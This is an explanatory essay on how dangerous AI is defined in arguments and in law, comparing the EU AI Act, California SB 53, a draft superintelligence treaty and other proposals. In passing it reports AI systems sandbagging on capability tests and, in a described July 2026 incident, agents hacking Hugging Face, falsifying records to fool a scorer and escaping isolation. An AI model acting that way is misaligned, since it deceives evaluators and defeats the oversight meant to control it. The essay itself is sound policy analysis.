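Averages can also hide disagreement. The mean estimate would be 10% if every expert said 10%, and also if four-fifths of them said 1% and the rest said 46%. When experts aren't told which systems to consider, some of that disagreement could arise because some pictured today's chatbots and others pictured the AI of 2030.

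### When a word changes its meaning

An argument, like a forecast, can go wrong if an important word changes meaning between premises, which philosophers call equivocation. The change is obvious in "Banks hold money, and rivers have banks, so rivers have something that holds money", but harder to notice with a word like "intelligence".

In 2022 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon charged the standard argument for existential risk from AI with this fault. As they present it, the argument has two premises:

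1. AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis).

Müller and Cannon say that premise 1 needs "intelligence" to mean *general* intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, which includes the ability to think about one's goals and decide whether they are worth pursuing. Premise 2 needs it to mean *instrumental* intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never ask itself why it was counting grains of sand, as a generally intelligent one might, but they argue that we then have no reason to expect it to become superintelligent and escape control. If the word has the same meaning in both premises, at least one of them is false. They accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or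 used it badly.

One reply to Müller and Cannon is that people could lose control of a system that has only instrumental intelligence. A system that was better than everyone at hacking, strategy and persuasion could defeat them without questioning its goal, just as a chess program beats a grandmaster without evaluating whether chess matters. To rebut this, Müller and Cannon would have to show that such skill requires the kind of reflection that improves goals.

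Another reply is that a superintelligent system would reflect on its goals, but that reflection would not improve them, because the system would judge them by the values it already had. Carlsmith gives the example of a sophisticated AI system programmed to lose at chess. As it became more intelligent, it would not start to see that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty, even after learning what people mean by "good". The philosopher Leonard Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence need not have morally adequate goals.

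These replies answer the charge that the argument is invalid, but they leave open how likely different combinations of intelligence and goals are. The orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds are possible, so intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. Carlsmith's own six premises depend less on the word "intelligence" than the argument Müller and Cannon attack does, and he invites readers to replace the word with the list of abilities he has in mind. A forecaster who expects reflection to improve a system's goals can then account for this by assigning a lower probability to premise 3 or 4.

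Critics can also change a definition by accident. Carlsmith once pointed out in an online comment that the passage a critic had quoted from his report was not his definition of the systems he was concerned with, and he restated the three APS conditions. An objection to the wrong passage doesn't refute Carlsmith's argument, even if the objection is sound.

A similar exchange took place in the comments on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*. Yudkowsky mocked Carlsmith's estimate of "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter replied that this was false, because the 80% was the chance of *strong incentives* to build *APS systems*. Strong incentives are a higher standard than someone trying, and APS systems are a much narrower class than agentic AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

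The commenter who corrected him would give the premise a probability of about 90 or 95%, and agrees that Carlsmith's report suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy. The commenter's remaining doubt is about the definition. By the time people can build APS systems, a different kind of system that narrowly fails the definition, perhaps because it plans without much understanding of power, might be more competitive. A third participant thought the incentives were already strong under almost any definition, since companies were plainly trying to build such systems, and offered to bet on it. The sales of AI agents described earlier support this view about agents, but are weaker evidence about strategic awareness, because a customer who pays for an agent to write software is not necessarily paying for one that understands power.

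In academic writing, the definition often shifts from "AI" to "AGI". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that when the discussion turned to consciousness or self-awareness, it quickly moved from AI to AGI and the "singularity", a supposed moment of runaway progress. AGI itself remained "notoriously ill-defined". They also object that calculated probabilities make speculation seem precise and impartial.

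Bareis and colleagues' findings are a fair warning about the papers they sampled, but the sample leaves out much of the debate. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the subject. Their complaint about consciousness also doesn't apply to arguments that never require it, such as Carlsmith's. Numbers can mislead readers in the way the review describes, but they also make it possible to spot mistakes that words would hide. Nobody would have noticed a contradiction if the forecaster in the invented example had called the risk from both classes "significant".

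### A check for readers

A reader can test an argument or a forecast about dangerous AI in four steps:

1. Write down the definition once, and put it in place of "AGI", "superintelligence" or "advanced AI" wherever the word appears.
2. For each premise, name a system that would make it true. If premise 1 is true because of a chatbot and premise 5 because of a machine that can outfight every army, the argument needs a further step from one to the other.
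3. Check that the end date and the meaning of "catastrophe" stay the same.
4. Choose a smaller class inside the defined one and estimate its risk separately. If the smaller class comes out as more dangerous, either a number is wrong or the premises have missed a route.

Metaculus forecasts that AGI will probably arrive by about 2032. Its definition of AGI is a system that can hold a two-hour conversation, answer exam and programming questions, and direct the assembly of a model car. The first system to pass these tests might also be able to outwit all of humanity, but the forecast is not evidence of that. It therefore doesn't support the claim that humanity has about six years to prepare for a system that can outwit it.

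## Writing the definition into laws and company rules

A law has to let developers know in advance whether it covers their systems, and nobody can yet measure agentic planning or strategic awareness well enough for that. Legislators and companies therefore use measurable stand-ins that they hope go together with danger, mainly the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue and the results of capability tests. Some campaigners want rules that forbid developers from pursuing a named goal, superintelligence.

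### Computation and revenue

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

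California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with "greater than 10^26" operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Counting operations has the advantage that developers can do it early. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the AI Act's explanatory text, companies are expected to know before a model is finished that it will exceed the threshold, because training takes so much planning. Of Carlsmith's three conditions, the count tracks only advanced capability, and only loosely. It cannot show whether a model plans.

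The computation needed to reach a given level of capability also falls over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that it falls threefold each year. At that rate, abilities that take 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four. Single inventions can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the requirement about sevenfold.

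European legislators anticipated the problem. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with tests of what models can do. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, a high-impact capability is one that matches or exceeds those recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. A model among the best in the world in 2025 could therefore fall below the standard by 2028, even though it would be no worse at hacking. This makes sense if defences have improved as fast as the leading models, but otherwise the standard could exclude a model that is still dangerous.

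SB 53 adds a revenue test. Every developer of a frontier model has to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but the heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies. Revenue is a reasonable basis for deciding which companies can handle the most compliance work, but a poor one for deciding which systems are dangerous, because it tracks none of the APS conditions. In the law's opening findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then require further legislation.

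### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to check for advanced capability. SB 53 requires this testing but leaves the details to the companies. Each large developer must publish a framework that defines its thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The framework must also describe how the developer tests models against those thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one.

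A test of this kind can be quite close to Carlsmith's condition. OpenAI's hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, measured one of the skills he counts as granting power. They also required some planning, though only towards a goal the testers had set.

The law works mainly by holding companies to what they have published. A large developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. It can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that found its latest model above a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, but it would have to explain why in public. That requirement is a weak deterrent unless journalists and rivals are paying attention.

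Capability tests have two further drawbacks. They happen after at least part of the training, so developers can't use them to find out before training whether a planned model will be dangerous. They also depend on the model showing what it can do. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, so failing a test doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing.

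### Does any rule cover loss of control?

SB 53 does not mention planning or strategic awareness as such, but it does cover some of what a system with those properties might do. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

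- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The last of these deals directly with loss of control. Large developers must assess the risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. But the law has no test for loss of control, and its list of definitions includes neither "control" nor "loss of control".

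Developers must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company's computers, shows how much depends on this wording. No one was reported hurt, so the clause on loss of control would not apply. The clause on deception might, because some of the agents falsified their records to fool a scorer during a test designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the scorer they were trying to fool was not switched on, and that cheating on a test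 does not show an increased risk of catastrophe. A lawyer for the state could answer that the risk is increased when a group of agents hides its conduct while attacking a real company. Both readings are defensible, which is a problem for a clause meant to give early warning.

The European definition could miss the case for a different reason. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. This limit suits dangers that come from customers better than it suits Carlsmith's worry, since a system that seeks power can do so from the laboratory. SB 53 addresses that worry better because it expressly covers internal use.

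### Forbidding superintelligence

The rules so far let companies build powerful systems as long as they take precautions. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, instead calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. The institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, has collected 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition.

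The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it more loosely, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The press release's wording would forbid a system that beat everyone at 60% of tasks, while the introduction's would allow it. Neither wording covers a machine that is superhuman only at hacking. Neither requires a system to plan or to understand power, although a machine that outperformed everyone at nearly everything could presumably do both.

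Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that the call could not be put into practice without measures that few signatories would like. He could not see how research would continue if developers had to show that superintelligence was safe before building it, and he feared a global authority with unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

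Tegmark is right that a public demand can come before a legal definition. But as Ball pointed out, the next step would be harder for superintelligence than in Tegmark's comparison, because a factory inspector can check a worker's age, whereas nobody can examine a half-trained model and determine whether it will outperform all humans. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, takes it to forbid any action with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. That is closer to a workable rule, but people would still dispute how large the chance is. Someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years would conclude that the rule forbids nothing at present, while someone who expects it in two years would apply the rule to the leading companies' next models.

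### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues try to solve this problem by drafting an international agreement that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012.

Their draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI whose superhuman cognitive performance means it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition includes planning and, in effect, strategic awareness, since no system could carry out such a plan without understanding what power makes possible. It would be close to circular as a premise, because it makes the claim that superintelligence could destroy humanity true by definition, though it leaves open whether such a system *would* do so. It would be useless by itself as a legal test, because the only conclusive proof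 that a system met it would be the destruction of humanity.

The draft therefore adds a presumption. If anyone exceeds its limits on training without permission, the parties to the agreement "shall" assume that the aim was to create superintelligence. Inspectors then never need to decide whether a system is superintelligent or what its makers intended. They only have to check the following limits:

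| Activity | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Any training | Above 10^22 operations, but within the limits above | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

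The limit on chips makes the limits on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Anyone training a forbidden model in a reasonable time would therefore need a larger cluster, which is harder to hide. During approved training, American and Chinese inspectors would be on site to check that the developers used only methods on an approved list. A technical body set up under the agreement could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

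Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They set the limit at 10^24 training operations because that is below the level at which they expect danger with present methods. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that many, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded the limit. The draft would forbid anyone from training such models again, even though most are harmless. It allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

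A fixed limit on computation would become less effective as AI systems came to need less of it, so the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. This restriction is the draft's most controversial part and its most necessary. Such research is harder to detect than a data centre, which inspectors can find by its electricity use and cooling, because a researcher may need only a whiteboard to invent a more efficient method. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and they argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They accept that the agreement might fail if a different kind of AI worked with far less computation, and that the political will for such an agreement did not exist in 2025.

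### Limiting Property X

A rule could instead target the properties that make a capable system dangerous. In 2023 Matteucci and colleagues listed several options, including a cap on capability and a cap on Property X, their name for the combination of agency, planning and strategic awareness. They explored a milder policy of steering developers towards systems with little of Property X, but did not develop the cap itself.

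The scheme has two stages. Because testing for Property X would be expensive and intrusive, a regulator would first look for signs of high capability or weak supervision, such as heavy computation, many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or little human involvement. It would then assess only the systems that showed these signs. If a system scored above a certain level, its developer would have to complete further tests before continuing. Inspectors could also choose some systems at random, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material.

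This is the only proposal here that would directly examine all the properties that explain why a machine might seek power. But someone still has to write the scoring guide, and there is no agreed way to measure what it would score. Matteucci and colleagues think that a vague concept is good enough to start with, because regulators would learn from applying it. That is reasonable if a high score leads to more tests, but it would be unfair if it led to a ban. A company could then lose a product because two inspectors disagreed about whether it was planning.

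The drawbacks of a strict cap have also grown since 2023. Matteucci and colleagues expected them to be felt most in areas such as military operations, long-term financial strategy and autonomous science. Companies now sell agents that plan for ordinary office and programming work, so a low cap would affect a large part of the industry. A high cap might be more acceptable, but developers could try to get under it by dividing an agent into parts that each scored low, as Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive shows.

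### Limiting control and knowledge

Some critics think all these rules regulate the wrong thing. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a system's effect on the world depends less on how clever it is than on what it knows and what it is able to do. He summarises this in a formula:

$$\text{competence} = IKC + KC + C$$

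*I* is intelligence, *K* is relevant knowledge and *C* is control, meaning the actions available to the system. Each is a score from 0 to 1. The first term stands for new discoveries, the second for following known procedures, and the third for the effects of control alone, as when a foolish ruler inherits an army.

A system that scores 1 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.2 for control has a competence of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Halving its intelligence reduces its competence only to 0.35, while halving its control reduces it to 0.2. Luuk therefore recommends that sensitive actions require approval from several people or a physical key, that AI systems only give advice by default, and that organisations keep critical knowledge in separate compartments. For example, a bank could let an AI system prepare large transfers but require two employees to release them.

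He also uses a simulation to argue that intelligence speeds up discovery by a limited amount. An agent has to find ideas that work by testing them. With probability β it picks a good idea straight away, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share *r* of the ideas would work. The more intelligent agent's advantage in speed is

$$M = \frac{r + (1-r)\,a}{r + (1-r)\,b}$$

Here *a* is the more intelligent agent's β and *b* is the other agent's. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, the more intelligent agent is 1.7 times faster when half the ideas work and 4.8 times faster when a tenth do. With these values, it can never be more than nine times faster, however few ideas work. When Luuk added compulsory waits for approval to the simulated digital setting, the advantage in a similar comparison fell from 8.6 to 2.8.

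These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The limit of nine exists because both agents choose from the same pool and each test takes them equally long. A more intelligent agent might think of ideas that the other never would, or devise a quicker test. Approvals reduce the ratio largely because they add the same wait to both agents' times. If one agent needs 10 days and another needs 90, a compulsory 30-day wait reduces the ratio from nine to three, but the first agent still finishes 80 days earlier. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems.

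A more serious difficulty is that a system can use its intelligence to gain control. In the formula, a system that breaks into a computer increases its own *C*. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the isolation meant to separate them. Luuk replies that a superintelligent system would not necessarily find a fatal flaw in every defence, and that it would also need the information and access to exploit a flaw before anyone responded. He concedes that his safeguards are weakest where everything is digital, as in automated financial transfers, and today's agents do most of their work in digital settings.

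Luuk argues against limiting intelligence because nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence quickly enough if it were improving itself within days, and if it were improving slowly, limits on control would work too. The first point does not apply to the draft treaty, which would set its limits before training begins. The second is hasty, because slow improvement would also give the system time to look for a way around those limits on control. But he is right that a cap on intelligence does nothing about a moderately capable system that somebody has put in charge of a power grid. In Matteucci and colleagues' terms, his rules reduce exposure and the treaty reduces the hazard, so a government could adopt both.

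### A small dangerous model and a large harmless one

Two invented models show which systems each rule would cover. The small one took 5 × 10^23 operations to train and belongs to a start-up with revenue of $20 million. It is better at hacking than any human team and works for days without help. The large one took 2 × 10^26 operations and belongs to a company with revenue of $3 billion. It translates and summarises documents on almost any subject, but it is poor at hacking, persuasion and science. Both companies sell their models in Europe and California.

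| Rule | Small, dangerous model | Large, harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption (10^25 operations) | Missed | Caught, but the company can contest it |
| EU designation by the Commission | Caught if the Commission acts | Already covered |
| SB 53 (10^26 operations) | Missed | Caught |
| SB 53's extra duties ($500 million in revenue) | Missed | Caught |
| A company's own capability threshold | Caught if the start-up has one and tests honestly | Cleared |
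| Property X assessment | Caught if the regulator selects it | Selected for its size, then probably cleared |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Draft treaty | Needs approval, which inspectors can refuse | Forbidden without an exception |
| Luuk's limits on control | Restricted where it could do harm | Restricted in the same way |

The small model is below the European threshold by a factor of 20 and below California's by a factor of 200. If the computation needed to train a model with the same abilities falls by a factor of three each year, then in under five years a model that would take 10^26 operations today would need only as many as the small model. The Commission could designate the small model even though it is below the threshold, but somebody would first have to notice it. Several of the criteria for designation, such as the number of parameters and the amount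 of training data, also measure size, so they would count against designating it.

The result could change if the start-up had made its model from a larger one. SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training as well as in later modifications, but its wording does not mention the common method of training a small model from scratch on a large model's answers. In Europe, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a smaller version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose. That alone would not place it in the group with systemic risk.

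The harm from these mistakes depends on what the rules require. The large model's owner has to write reports in California, and in Europe it can argue from test results that its model poses no systemic risk. Under the draft treaty, it could not train the model at all. Missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake under the existing laws, because the start-up could release a model with superhuman hacking ability without having to tell a regulator under either threshold.

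### The rules in late 2026

The European threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act. California's threshold is due for review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

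Those three criteria favour computation, since a capability test can't give an answer before training and a planning test would currently fail all three. But computation is harder to verify than it seems. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some of the leading models, because companies do not publish the figures. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer to tell them whether a model has crossed 10^26 operations.
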